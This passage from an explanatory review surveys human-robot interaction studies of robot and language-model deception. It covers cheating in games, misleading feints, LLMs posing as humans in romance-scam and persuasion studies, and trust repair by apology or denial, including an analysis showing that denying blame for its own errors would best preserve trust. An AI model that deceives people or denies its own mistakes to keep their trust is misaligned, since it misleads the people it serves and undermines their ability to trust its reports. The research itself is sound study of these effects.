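After the game, people answered open questions about the robot in writing. Two coders, who did not know which version each person had played, judged whether the person had described the robot as an agent, or as having beliefs, intentions or desires. Cheating led to significantly more of both kinds of description than the stretch did, but swearing and insults did not. One player complained of the robot's "callousness" in rigging the game and its "smug attitude". People also rated the cheating robot as less fair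 and less honest than each of the others, although it had cheated where they could see it.

This is evidence against the idea that breaking any norm makes people see a robot as an agent, but it is not decisive. People did not describe the cheating robot as an agent significantly more often than they did the robots that swore or insulted people, so the experiment does not establish that cheating has a special effect. The robot also repeated the same curse or insult both times, while the way it cheated varied with the gestures in play. Yasuda and colleagues acknowledge that this repetition may have made the robot seem more mechanical.

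### How 12 people explained the same feint

A misleading arm movement is subtler than a change of hand in rock-paper-scissors. Dragan and colleagues used their bottle game to find out how people interpret such a movement. The 12 players, aged 20 to 44, each had two practice rounds, in which the arm reached directly for each bottle in turn. The researchers then moved the bottles slightly, and in the round that counted, the arm feinted. Players scored more the faster they identified and took the robot's target bottle.

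Afterwards, the researchers asked players whether the arm had at first seemed to be going for the other bottle. They asked those who said yes whether this was intentional and whether the robot was reasoning about which bottle the player would expect it to take. All 12 players gave an opinion on intention, so they had evidently all noticed the misleading start.

Seven of the 12 players thought that the robot had deceived them intentionally. Three attributed the feint to the arm's mechanics, and two to a programmer. One of the three said that "it had to stretch its arm out". The practice rounds had shown the arm reaching directly for either bottle, but the bottles' new positions may have made this explanation seem plausible. Dragan and colleagues count the two who named a programmer among those who saw no intention, but both thought a person had designed the movement, so only three players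 explained the feint without referring to anyone's plan.

After the feint, players rated the robot as more of an adversary (p < 0.001), more engaging (p = 0.032) and less trustworthy (p < 0.01). Their ratings of its intelligence rose by an average of 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, but this increase was not statistically significant. When the researchers corrected for testing several ratings at once, only the changes in adversary and trustworthiness ratings remained significant.

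Most of the changes were larger among players who thought the feint was intentional. The exception was the adversary rating, which rose significantly in both groups. Dragan and colleagues suggest that this was because even an accidental feint had helped the robot win. One player who saw the feint as intentional did not lower his trust rating, arguing that the robot had not broken the rules. Others agreed that it had kept to the rules but trusted it less because they now knew it could trick them.

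A sample of 12 can show very little about how common each interpretation is. Seven out of 12 is 58%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 85%, so a large majority of people might see intention, or a large majority might not. Comparing seven people with five gives even weaker evidence, and Dragan and colleagues call those findings very preliminary.

With 12 people and two ratings each, the study can detect large changes in ratings but would often miss moderate ones. A change has to be about 0.9 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of reaching significance, so the result for intelligence is not evidence that the feint left that rating unchanged.

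Every player also saw the same sequence of rounds, a problem that more players would not have solved. Players rated the robot after two easy practice rounds and again after a harder round that counted. A robot that reached directly for a bottle, but too fast for the player to react, might also have seemed a better and more engaging adversary. To isolate the effect of deception, the researchers would have needed a second group whose robot won without deceiving them.

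### Why being caught can make a robot seem more mindful

To see a feint as a trick, people have to assume that the robot has a goal, and usually that it has some grasp of what its opponent will think. They have no reason to assume this when a robot reaches directly for a bottle, because a simple rule explains its behaviour. When it reaches towards one bottle and then turns to another, people can explain both movements by supposing that it wants the second bottle and is trying to mislead its opponent.

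Larger studies give some support to this account. Esposito and colleagues report that in the tower-defence game described earlier, by De Oliveira, Donadoni and colleagues, the robot's deceptive movements significantly increased players' impression that it had wanted to win. They also review a study of 60 people by Ayub, Morales and Banerjee (2021), in which misleading paths made a robot seem significantly more intelligent and more entertaining. That second result makes it more likely that the small rise in perceived intelligence in the bottle game was real.

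People can continue to see a robot as having a mind after it stops cheating. In the rock-paper-scissors experiment, people still described the cheating robot as an agent after at least ten more rounds of ordinary play. Yasuda and colleagues compare this with the psychologist Albert Michotte's experiments on moving shapes. People who saw one square hurry away from another perceived both as alive and as having desires, but only while the shapes kept moving towards their goals.

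Some lies do not have this effect. In an experiment by Wijnen, Coenen and Grzyb (2017), which Esposito and colleagues also review, a robot denied its own mistake and blamed the person working with it. The 14 participants did not rate it as significantly more intelligent or human-like afterwards. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate change. Shifting blame also takes less skill than a well-timed feint, so people may have given the robot no credit for it.

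Engagement seems to depend less on whether people think the deception is intentional. In *No Fair!!*, students found the game more engaging when the robot Nico cheated, either by changing its hand or by announcing a false result, even though they tended to take the false announcements for mistakes. Twenty rounds of rock-paper-scissors are monotonous, so anything unexpected probably makes the game more engaging. An intentional trick may increase engagement further by giving players an opponent to outguess, but it also affects what they think of that opponent. The students judged Nico's character more harshly when it changed its hand than when it misstated the result.

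### Deliberate signs of deception

If people often mistake a robot's deception for a fault, or don't notice it at all, a designer could make the robot show signs that it is lying. In *RoboLeaks* (2025), Esposito and colleagues propose that robots imitate the involuntary signs of stress that people can show when they lie, which psychologists call leakage. A robot could still tell a kind lie, such as praising a struggling student, while its face and voice hinted that the praise was not sincere. They expect this to make the robot more transparent and more human-like.

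The paper describes an experiment to test the proposal but leaves running it to future work. A student would play Mastermind, a game of guessing a hidden row of coloured pegs, with a Furhat robot, which has an animated face projected onto its head. The robot would mark each guess accurately with smaller pegs, but would also praise the student however badly the game was going. In one version it would give this false praise calmly. In another, it would widen its eyes as if afraid, blink 50% more often and raise the pitch of some words by 10 to 15 hertz. It would also repeat words, pause for 300 to 500 milliseconds and add fillers such as "uh". In a control version it would give only accurate, neutral feedback.

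Esposito and colleagues predict that students will find the robot with these signs the most human-like and the most intentional. They expect students to trust it more than the robot that lies calmly, but less than the honest one. They base this partly on earlier work in which people attributed intentions to a robot that seemed to glance briefly at an object without meaning to.

There are good reasons to doubt that the signs would work. Esposito and colleagues cite research by Levine showing that only higher vocal pitch and wider pupils are particularly reliable signs of human lying. Of these two, their planned robot would use only pitch. People who can't reliably spot a lie from another person's blinking or hesitation may do no better with a robot's. They might also take the stammering and pauses for a fault in the speech software, as Nico's opponents took its false announcements for errors.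 The planned practice session, in which students would get used to the robot's normal behaviour, should reduce this risk but would not remove it.

The design would also make some results hard to interpret. The honest robot would not praise anyone, so any difference between it and the lying robots could come from the praise rather than the lie. A version with deserved praise would separate the two effects. Students could also tell that the praise was undeserved by comparing it with the pegs, without noticing the robot's face or voice.

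The two aims of the proposal may also conflict. A student who recognises the signs knows that the praise is insincere and may no longer find it encouraging, while one who misses them is still fully deceived. Esposito and colleagues suggest that people might pick up the signs subconsciously, but then a signal too faint to spoil the praise would still have to keep the student informed. Their planned measures include ratings of the robot's transparency, but a direct test would be to ask students whether they believed the praise, whether they noticed anything wrong, and what they thought caused it.

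## How do trust and cooperation change once people learn a robot deceived them?

People usually rate a robot as less trustworthy once they know it has deceived them. It is less clear whether they also treat it differently, because few experiments let people interact with the robot again after they find out.

### Cheating robots and cheating people

In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (2014), Ullman, Leite and colleagues tested whether people judge a cheating robot as harshly as a cheating person. They made videos of Battleship, a board game in which players hide ships on a grid and take turns calling out squares to shoot at. A player called Kevin followed the rules in one video but in another moved a ship to avoid a hit and announced that the shot had missed. Kevin was a man in the videos shown to 87 people and a NAO robot in those shown to another 92. Each participant rated both the honest and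 the dishonest Kevin on seven-point scales.

| Average rating | Honest man | Cheating man | Honest robot | Cheating robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 5.38 | 1.88 | 5.63 | 2.36 |
| Intelligence | 4.68 | 4.48 | 4.95 | 5.22 |
| Intentionality | 5.02 | 5.81 | 4.91 | 5.29 |

Cheating lowered trust in the man by 3.5 points and in the robot by 3.27, which is not a significant difference. Viewers rated the robot as more intelligent than the man, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Cheating also made the robot seem slightly more intelligent and the man slightly less so, a significant difference (p = 0.01).

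Ullman and colleagues suggest that viewers may have compared each player with others of its kind. Moving a ship is a crude trick for a man but a surprising one for a robot. If they are right, viewers rated the robot (2.36) and the man (1.88) by different standards, so the ratings do not show that people trust a cheating robot more than a cheating man.

The robot's trustworthiness score fell by more than half the length of the scale, but this probably exaggerates the effect of most deceptions. The score averaged ratings of fairness, honesty and trustworthiness, and anyone who has just watched a player cheat will rate that player low on the first two. Viewers also saw both versions, which made the contrast obvious. But they lost nothing when Kevin cheated, so a victim might have reacted more strongly.

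### Does deception damage moral trust more than performance trust?

A robot that cheats successfully has shown some skill, so people might doubt its honesty without doubting its ability. *I Don’t Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) describes psychological research that gives a reason to expect this. People give successes more weight than failures when they judge competence, so a mathematician who solves a hard problem still seems competent after making a mistake in addition. They give failures more weight when they judge integrity, so a student who cheats on one exam gets little credit for taking the others honestly.

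In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, Jelínek and Fischer (2023) measured both kinds of trust while people played a guessing game with a humanoid robot about 32 cm tall. A hidden operator controlled the robot, which mimed or described a word for its partner to guess. The partner could win a chocolate but might lose it by guessing wrong. In the first three parts of the game, the robot showed its competence, talked about objects in the room and explained its limitations. In the fourth part, it broke their working agreement, for example by being mean or suddenly playing against its partner.

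Participants completed the MDMT questionnaire after each part. The analysis covered only 14 of the 24 participants because technical problems had disrupted the other sessions. Moral trust was significantly lower after the robot turned against its partner than after the first part (p = 0.003), while performance trust did not change significantly (p = 0.07).

This is weak evidence that performance trust did not fall. With 14 people, a p-value of 0.07 is quite compatible with a real fall, and Jelínek and Fischer do not report a direct test of whether moral trust fell more than performance trust. Every participant also went through the parts in the same order, so by the fourth part the robot had already told them about its weaknesses, which may have lowered their opinion of its ability.

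The robot's behaviour was a betrayal, but only some of it could count as deception, because being mean conveys nothing false. Playing against a teammate would be deceptive if the robot gave misleading clues while appearing to help, but the description of the experiment does not mention false clues. *Would You Trust Me Now?*, a laboratory study by Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, found a similar pattern, in which integrity violations reduced moral trust more, while competence violations affected performance trust.

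### The pattern across 16 studies

The review by Esposito and colleagues covers 2,663 people in 16 studies published between 2010 and 2023. One study accounts for 1,565 of those people, and several others had fewer than 40. The review includes only studies in which the participants were themselves deceived, so it excludes experiments like the Battleship videos.

Five of the eight studies that measured trust found that it fell. In these studies, a robot blamed its partner for a mistake, gave bad advice in a card game, made misleading movements (two studies) or lied about the presence of police in a driving simulation. The results of the other three were less straightforward:

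- In the whack-a-mole game, trust fell when the robot referee went from honest to dishonest and rose when it went the other way.
- Exercise robots that claimed to have feelings or preferences scored higher for trustworthiness than one that made no social conversation.
- The largest study examined whether a robot could reduce blame by explaining its actions in terms of what it wanted.

Esposito and colleagues conclude that deception can reduce trust, but can also increase engagement and improve performance. They rate the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate, and warn that researchers may be less likely to publish studies that find no effect.

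The results look less mixed given what the participants knew. Most people who used the exercise robots thought the robots were not deceptive, or were deceptive in an acceptable way, so they had not discovered a betrayal. In the driving simulation, people learned after the drive that the robot had lied, and their trust fell both in the laboratory and online. The review is therefore not good evidence that people are indifferent to a lie once they discover it. It does show that a robot can say something false and gain trust if people don't notice the falsehood or don't object to it.

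In some studies, misleading movements made robots both more entertaining and less trusted. People may enjoy playing against a robot that bluffs but not want its advice.

The review is less clear about whether people avoid a robot after losing trust in it. It concludes that people were less likely to accept further interactions, but it also reports that whack-a-mole players were no less willing to play again after learning that the referee had lied. That study had only 24 players, so it could have missed a moderate drop in willingness. Little is at stake in another round of whack-a-mole, so someone might play again with a dishonest referee but refuse to let it handle their medicine.

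### Do people share less or ignore the robot's advice?

In the trust game reviewed by Esposito and colleagues, 14 adults entrusted significantly fewer tokens to a robot after it denied its own mistake and blamed them for it. They also rated the robot as less friendly, kind and responsible. However, they may have been reacting to the mistake or the unfair blame as much as to the lie.

In the memory card game, played by 37 people, those who received more wrong suggestions were less willing to accept later ones. Players also rated the deceptive robot as less reliable and had less faith in its capabilities. But it makes sense to ignore a robot that keeps giving wrong advice, whether it is dishonest or just bad at the game. The robot also had no obvious motive to deceive players, because it did not benefit from the advice. The experiment shows that people become less willing to follow a robot's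 advice when it keeps proving wrong, but not that this happens because they feel deceived.

The search game mentioned earlier separates failure from selfishness by making both do the same damage. As Trivedi and colleagues describe it, a person and a robot search for objects over ten rounds, and the person cannot see what the robot collects. After each round, the person decides whether to add the robot's score to the team's or discard it, and only then learns what the robot collected.

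| Object | Effect on team score | Effect on finder's own score | What it suggests about a robot that collects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold star | +100 | 0 | It is a good teammate |
| Red circle | −100 | 0 | It is unreliable |
| Pink triangle | −100 | +100 | It is selfish |

About 100 people played this version online, and preliminary results from Trivedi and colleagues indicate that the moral violation significantly affected trust. Their planned 3D version replaces the circle with a fire and the triangle with a life potion, so that players would not have to memorise what each shape means.

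Even a clear difference would have two possible explanations. People might discard the selfish robot's score because they resent its behaviour. Even without resentment, they might distrust it more because they expect a selfish robot to take the triangle again whenever it can, whereas an unreliable one could do better next time.

The selfish robot is also not clearly deceptive. It takes points for itself while nobody is watching, but it never denies this, and the game shows what it took after every round. The experiment therefore compares two ways of letting down a partner. Trivedi and colleagues proposed adding a robot that misleads the player through a live chat, which would bring the game much closer to deception.

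### Do people retaliate when a robot breaks a promise?

Sebo and colleagues gave 82 people, mostly students, a chance to retaliate against a robot. Each person played ten one-minute rounds of a shooting game against a NAO robot called Echo. Players scored by shooting asteroids. Occasionally, one player received a power-up and could either destroy all the asteroids on the screen or immobilise the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds.

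Before the third round, Echo promised not to immobilise the player, but it did so during the round. It made this look like a mistake to about half the players by exclaiming that it had hit the wrong button, and intentional to the rest by celebrating. After the round, Echo either apologised or denied having immobilised the player. The players received power-ups of their own in rounds 4, 6 and 9.

The researchers had programmed Echo in advance to make the promise and break it, and had also set the winner of each round. The excuse about the wrong button was therefore false too, although players could not know this during the game.

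In round 4, 45% of players who had seen Echo celebrate immobilised it, compared with 21.4% of those who had heard it say it had hit the wrong button. Most players earned more points by blasting asteroids (about 90 on average) than by immobilising Echo (about 58). Many of those who immobilised Echo at the first opportunity were willing to give up points to punish it, and later gave retaliation as a reason. One said they wanted to get back at Echo for lying.

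The difference between the groups had disappeared by the next opportunity. Based on the published percentages, players who had seen Echo celebrate immobilised it in 15 of their 80 later choices (about 19%), and the others did so in 18 of 84 (about 21%). Rounds 4 and 6 started less than three minutes apart.

The experiment cannot show whether people forgave Echo within three minutes. Echo broke its promise to everyone, so the experiment did not measure how often people would have immobilised a robot that kept its word. A rate of about 20% may be normal for this game, in which case the retaliation had ended, or both groups may have remained more hostile than they would otherwise have been. A third group whose robot kept its promise would have settled the question.

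Fifty of the 82 players never retaliated by immobilising Echo, while 11 immobilised it every time they could. Twenty players said afterwards that they had promised Echo not to immobilise it. Although Echo had broken its side of the bargain, 90% of them never immobilised it, compared with 51.6% of the other 62. They also trusted Echo more, and Sebo and colleagues suggest that they may have been trusting people to begin with. The researchers did not assign anyone to make a promise, so the result doesn't show that promising makes people more forgiving.

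### Ratings and behaviour do not always match

After the game, Echo's players rated their trust in it on a seven-point scale. Those who had immobilised it in round 4 gave it an average of 2.70, compared with 3.27 for those who had not. The relationship was fairly weak (r = −0.29), so a player's rating is a poor predictor of whether they retaliated. Players who agreed more strongly that Echo had lied to them trusted it less, and this relationship was considerably stronger (r = −0.56).

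The mismatch was clearest among players who saw Echo celebrate and then heard it deny what it had done. Of these, 60% immobilised it at the first opportunity, at least twice the rate in any other group. Yet their final trust ratings did not differ significantly from those of the other groups. Sebo and colleagues suggest that retaliation was an immediate, emotional response, whereas players answered the questionnaire after they had time to reflect.

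Another possible explanation is Echo's later behaviour. By the end of the game, players had seen several uneventful rounds, and in round 8 Echo had received a power-up and chosen to blast asteroids instead of immobilising the player. A questionnaire given straight after round 3 might have matched players' behaviour better. The researchers also did not measure trust before the promise, so the ratings cannot show how much trust Echo lost.

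What people do also depends on the consequences for them. Players could easily express anger by immobilising Echo, even if they lost some points, so their behaviour could exaggerate any lasting loss of trust. A worker's job may require them to keep working with a warehouse robot they distrust, which could hide a lasting loss of trust.

*Red or Blue Door* describes a virtual-reality maze experiment on how people behave after a robot lets them down, either by mistake or by choice. The distinction matters for design because a robot can perform well and still have priorities its partner does not share.

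### What does hiding a machine's identity show?

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), studied a different deception, in which people did not know whether their partner was a machine. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma online, about half with another person and half with a bot that chose its moves by learning from the game. Within each group, the researchers told some players the truth about their partner and others the opposite.

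The bot rewarded cooperation, tentatively forgave lapses and punished a partner who repeatedly refused to cooperate. People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans. The gap arose mainly because cooperation between humans declined as the game went on. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less with any partner they believed to be a bot, which cancelled out the bot's advantage when they were truthfully told it was a bot.

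In the first round, whether players thought their partner was a bot or a human made no significant difference to how much they cooperated. In the second and third rounds, players who thought they were facing a bot cooperated less than those who thought they were facing a human, even after the partner had made the same moves. Another 190 people were told before playing that they would do better if they treated the bot like a human, but this made essentially no difference.

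The bot's learning may have widened the gap. Its expected payoff started at the level of mutual cooperation and dropped when people didn't cooperate, which made the bot less likely to try to establish cooperation. People cooperated less when they knew they were playing with a bot, so its expected payoff fell further, which probably gave them less reason to cooperate in later rounds.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues show that a machine can gain cooperation by passing as human, but not what happens when people find out, because nobody discovered during the game that the label was false. The researchers, not the bot, gave participants the false label before play began.

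Someone who discovered halfway through that a supposedly human partner was a bot would learn both that the partner was a machine and that someone had lied about it. The ten-point penalty roughly indicates the effect of learning that the partner is a machine, but it doesn't measure the effect of learning about the lie. To separate the two, researchers could reveal at round 25 that the partner is a bot, both to people who had been told it was human and to people who had been told nothing about it. If the first group then cooperated less than the second, the lie would be the likely reason.

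More recent work suggests that how much less people cooperate with machines than with other people depends on the situation. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a chatbot based on a large language model. A single exchange of messages before the game raised cooperation from 49% to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point to that. When they could communicate, people cooperated with the AI at least as much as with a human partner.

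People still played differently with the two kinds of partner. With a human, they most often played tit-for-tat, repeating the partner's last move, while with the AI they most often cooperated unconditionally. People are unlikely to keep cooperating with a chatbot that repeatedly breaks its word, as a truly unconditional strategy would require. The AI behaved in much the same way throughout the experiment, so people's strategies with it mostly show how they treat a machine that has given them no reason for suspicion.

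People also distinguish between kinds of machine. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), players were told that their opponent in a prisoner's dilemma was a human, a rule-based AI or a language model. Most aimed for long-term cooperation with the supposed human. They said they would betray the supposed rule-based AI earlier to find out how it punished them, and they cooperated with it less in the early rounds than with a supposed language model. A drop in cooperation with a machine can therefore be an attempt to learn its rules rather than a loss of trust.

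### When a language model deceives people

Language models let researchers study deception in open-ended conversation. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants chatted for seven days with two partners, a human operator and a language model posing as a human. Both followed the same instructions, based on the methods of romance scammers, who build a relationship before asking for money. At the end of the week, participants reported significantly more overall trust (p = 0.007) and emotional trust (p = 0.004) in the language model than in the human.

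The researchers then told the participants that one of their partners had been a language model, and 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. The conversations evidently contained clues, but participants understood them only when they had a reason to look for them.

Participants rated their trust before they discovered the deception. The ratings therefore measure how much trust there was to lose, which may be a good deal after a week of friendly conversation, but not whether participants felt betrayed or would have trusted the same model in another role the next day. Someone who learns that an online companion was a machine may also grieve for the relationship, a reaction that a game of rock-paper-scissors is unlikely to provoke.

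*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used more direct deception. The researchers instructed a language model to persuade people to choose a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. They allowed the model to lie and encouraged it to build rapport and respond to objections, but it could not change the answer it was defending. Each conversation lasted at least two turns and at most five minutes.

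Echo spoke lines that the researchers had written. The language model made up its own arguments, but the researchers had told it which answer to promote and allowed it to lie. The software agents in *When Agents Lie* decided for themselves to break their commitments, but those commitments were to other software agents, not to people.

None of these experiments has people interact again with a system they know chose to mislead them. People might respond differently to such a system. If a company instructed a chatbot to lie, a customer has good reason to blame the company and might trust the same model when someone else deploys it. If the model lied without being told to, changing the deployer would be less reassuring.

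### How long does the loss last, and does it spread to other robots?

The experiments measured people's reactions within minutes. Echo's players filled in their questionnaires at the end of a game that lasted less than 15 minutes, and the Battleship viewers rated Kevin as soon as each video ended. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* found that people said they were less willing to work with a robot again, but it did not record what they later did.

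Within a single session, some kinds of trust recover more easily than others. In the military game described earlier, Kox and colleagues found that after the partner explained that it had knowingly taken a dangerous route, people's opinion of its ability recovered, but their opinion of its benevolence and integrity did not. Jelínek and Fischer found that overall trust rose again after their robot apologised and behaved well, so a fall in moral trust need not be permanent.

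Whether a robot benefits from deceiving people depends partly on how long they distrust it afterward. In the calculation based on interdependence theory, which used invented payoffs, honesty was the better choice for a selfish robot only if distrust lasted at least eleven rounds. The extra retaliation against Echo lasted for only one opportunity. If that were the whole reaction, a robot with those payoffs would do better to lie. But the players may have remained wary in ways that their power-up choices did not reveal. The game is also a poor guide to what happens after a care robot lies to a patient, because the worst outcome for players was 15 seconds without a spaceship.

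It is even less certain whether one robot's lie damages trust in other robots. Ullman and colleagues suggest that people may hesitate to call a robot untrustworthy after one encounter. The whack-a-mole players tolerated lies from their own referee more than lies from robots in general, which suggests that they judged that robot separately from robots as a group. But the early rounds against supposed bots show that people also respond to a partner simply because it is a machine, so it is quite possible that a bad experience with one robot would affect how they treat the next.

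Distrust can reasonably spread further among robots than among people. Two robots that run the same software are likely to behave the same way, so someone deceived by one has grounds to distrust the other, whereas one shop assistant's dishonesty is little evidence about the assistant in the next shop. This reasoning would not apply to a robot of a different make, although people who know little about robots may not draw the distinction. Researchers could test how far distrust spreads by having a robot deceive people, then pairing them with an identical robot, a different robot or a human, and comparing how much they entrust to each.

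## Can an apology or explanation restore trust after a robot lies?

A robot that has lost someone's trust can try to win it back by what it says or does next, which researchers call trust repair. Esterwood and Robert, in *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI*, distinguish four main kinds. An apology expresses remorse and at least implicitly admits fault. A denial rejects the blame and usually shifts it to someone or something else. An explanation gives the reason for what happened. A promise says that the robot will do better.

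None of these strategies works reliably. In the studies the researchers reviewed, apologies repaired trust in three cases, failed in two and made matters worse in one, while explanations worked in one study and failed in five. The researchers later pooled 22 studies with 3,763 participants and compared attempts at repair with saying nothing. The attempts helped, and apologies and explanations helped most, but Esterwood considers the overall effect too small to be "practically meaningful" (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*).

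Most of this research concerns errors, such as dropping a package or leading someone the wrong way, and new work often has the same focus. For example, *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust* (2026) describes a plan to compare ordinary and humorous apologies after a robot makes an error while sorting boxes. A lie is harder to repair with words because it gives people reason to doubt what the robot tells them, including its apology. After an error, they only have to believe that the robot will be more accurate in future.

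### A false warning on the way to hospital

*Lying About Lying* (Rogers, Webber and Howard, 2023) studied how a robot might repair trust after a deliberate lie. In the study, 341 people online and 20 in a laboratory used a driving simulation. Participants read that they were rushing a friend to hospital and that the friend would die if they took too long. As they set off, a robot assistant told them that its sensors had detected police ahead and advised them to stay under the 20 mph speed limit. At the end of the drive, participants read that there had been no police and that they had asked the robot why it gave them false information. The robot then gave one of five replies.

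| The robot's reply | Apology? | Admits the deception? |
|---|---|---|
| "You have arrived at your destination." | No | No |
| "I am sorry." | Yes | No |
| "I am sorry that I deceived you." | Yes | Yes |
| It was sorry "from the bottom of my heart" and asked forgiveness for the deception | Yes | Yes |
| It was sorry, but had expected the driver to be upset and reckless, and had thought a lie was the best way to slow them down | Yes | Yes |

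In the laboratory, nine of the 20 drivers (45%) obeyed the warning and kept to the limit. A common reason was that they thought the robot knew more about the situation than they did. About 100 people online made the same drive without a robot, and people were about 3.5 times as likely to keep to the limit when the robot warned them. The lie clearly changed how people drove, but with only 20 drivers the 45% figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 23% to 68%).

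Participants rated their trust before the drive and again after the reply. No reply fully restored trust. The plain "I am sorry" restored significantly more trust than the others, and among the three replies that admitted the lie, the one with an explanation restored the most.

### Did people forgive a lie or excuse an error?

The success of the plain apology is hard to interpret. All the participants knew that the warning was false, but only those who heard an admission knew that the robot had meant to mislead them. The others could have assumed that a sensor had failed. This result worried Rogers and colleagues because such an apology exploits people's tendency to assume that a robot's false statements are system errors.

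An example with invented numbers shows how this could make a useless apology look like the best one. Suppose trust falls by 10 points when people think the robot made an error and by 30 when they think it lied. If 80% of those who hear "I am sorry" assume an error, their trust falls by an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 points, even if the apology does nothing. If a full confession tells everyone that the robot lied but restores 8 of the 30 points, trust falls by 22 points. The confession then looks worse than the apology, although it is the only reply that restored any trust.

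This is probably only part of the explanation. The reply that ignored the question also let people assume an error, yet the plain apology did better than that reply too. Saying sorry may have helped a little, or people may have disliked a robot that did not answer them. To measure how well a reply repairs trust after a lie, researchers would first have to tell everyone, through a source other than the robot, that the lie was deliberate, and then vary the reply.

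Rogers and colleagues may also have measured trust too early to see the full effect of an explanation. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game in which a robot teammate refused to come when called. The robot was helping someone else leave the building, so its refusal was neither an error nor a lie. It told half the players only that it was busy and told the other half why.

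On a ten-point scale, trust initially fell from about 8 to 4.3 without the explanation and 4.7 with it. By the end of the game, it had recovered to 6.2 without the explanation and 7.9 with it, a significant difference. The robot came back after 30 seconds and helped for the rest of the game, so its behaviour supported its explanation. The driving study ended before the robot could show whether it would be honest again.

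The robot pretends to have emotions in the emotional apology, and Esposito and colleagues count this as a second deception, used to excuse the first. A driver moved by the words "from the bottom of my heart" would be trusting the robot again because of another falsehood.

### Apology and denial after a broken promise

Among people, the best reply seems to depend on what the person did wrong. Sebo and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which participants acting as hiring managers watched a video of an accountant's job interview. The accountant was accused of filing a client's taxes incorrectly, either through ignorance of the tax code or on purpose. Participants trusted the accountant more after an apology than after a denial if the accusation was ignorance (a competence violation), but more after a denial if it was dishonesty (an integrity violation).

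The usual explanation is that people hold a single failure of honesty against someone more than a single failure of skill. Admitting a mistake therefore does little damage to trust, and showing remorse may more than make up for that damage. Admitting dishonesty removes any doubt that the speaker was dishonest, whereas denying it leaves some.

Sebo and colleagues tested whether the same holds for robots in their shooting game, where the robot Echo broke its promise not to immobilise the player. This was a deception, at least as the players experienced it. Echo either said it had pushed the wrong button, which made the broken promise look like a competence violation, or celebrated, which made it look like an integrity violation. It then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied pushing the button and said it did not know what had happened.

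Players were about twice as likely to retaliate at the first opportunity after a denial (43.9%) as after an apology (22.0%). The table shows how many players immobilised Echo in each of the four groups.

| Echo's first reaction | Echo then apologised | Echo then denied it |
|---|---|---|
| "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" | 14.3% | 28.6% |
| "Yes! You're immobilized!" | 30.0% | 60.0% |

Kim and colleagues' result would suggest the opposite, that denial works better after an integrity violation. The trust ratings at the end of the game fit that result more closely. When Echo had blamed the wrong button, players trusted it more if it apologised (3.54 on a seven-point scale) than if it denied responsibility (2.73). When it had celebrated, denial did slightly better than apology, but not significantly. So the ratings firmly support only the first half of the human pattern, that apology works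 better after a mistake.

Echo's denial was also much less believable than the accountant's, because players had just heard Echo celebrate, while the hiring managers had only an accusation to go on. Even so, the denial seems to have created some doubt. Players who had heard Echo celebrate agreed less strongly that it had lied if it denied pushing the button (5.05 out of 7) than if it apologised (6.50). The apology included the words "I promised I wouldn't, and I did". As in the driving study, an honest admission made the robot's dishonesty more obvious.

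The experiment doesn't show that either reply restored trust. Even the highest average rating was below the midpoint of the scale, and there was no comparison group that heard neither an apology nor a denial. Without one, the experiment also can't show whether an apology reduced retaliation or a denial increased it. There is some evidence that people dislike denials in themselves. In a laboratory study by Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, a robot's denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did, after both competence and integrity violations.

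### Why denial sometimes works

Denial did much better in Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*. Participants worked in a simulated hospital, where for each delivery of medicine they could send a robot by itself or steer it by remote control. Left to themselves, the robots failed a quarter of the time. These were errors, not deceptions. After each failure, the system reported it to the participant and the robot gave one of four kinds of reply:

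- a short explanation, such as that it had mixed up the room numbers
- a long explanation, such as that a smudge on its cameras had confused it and a staff member had now cleaned the lens
- an apology with a promise that it would not happen again
- a denial, such as "The problem was with the room info given to me".

The researchers estimated a model from the choices of 16 people over 60 deliveries each. In the model, a person's trust is either high or low, and each event has an estimated probability of changing it.

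| Reply after a failed delivery | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 88% | 0% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

Denial was best at preserving trust, and the long explanation at rebuilding it. But after a successful delivery, low trust became high trust 21% of the time, about twice as often as after a failure followed by the best reply.

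These estimates are rough. Even if participants had sent the robots out alone every time, there would have been only about 240 failures, or 60 for each kind of reply, so some of the smaller percentages may depend on a few cases. Each delivery also involved a robot with a different name, so the model describes trust in a fleet. People may have blamed a failure on one robot without doubting the next.

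If the estimates are right, a person who lets the robots make every delivery would have high trust about 84% of the time if the robots always denied responsibility, but 74% if they always gave a long explanation. A robot designed only to keep trust high would therefore learn to deny responsibility, even for its own mistakes. Mangalindan and colleagues warn against this. They accept denial when the robot is not at fault, but not when the denial hides the truth or shifts the blame, because the attempt to repair trust is then itself deceptive.

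The difference between this study and Echo's game probably depends largely on what people could check. According to Esterwood and Robert's review, a denial needs some doubt about the cause. In the studies they reviewed, denial worked in an experiment with audio recordings and failed in one with video, where participants could see what had happened. The hospital participants did not watch the failed deliveries, so a mistake in the room information was a plausible excuse, whereas Echo's players had seen and heard too much to believe a denial.

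A false denial is therefore most likely to work, and can do the most harm, where people cannot check it. But its success may not last. According to Sebo and colleagues, Kim's research found that when a denial of dishonesty turns out to be a lie, people trust the speaker less than if the speaker had apologised.

### What happens after repeated breaches?

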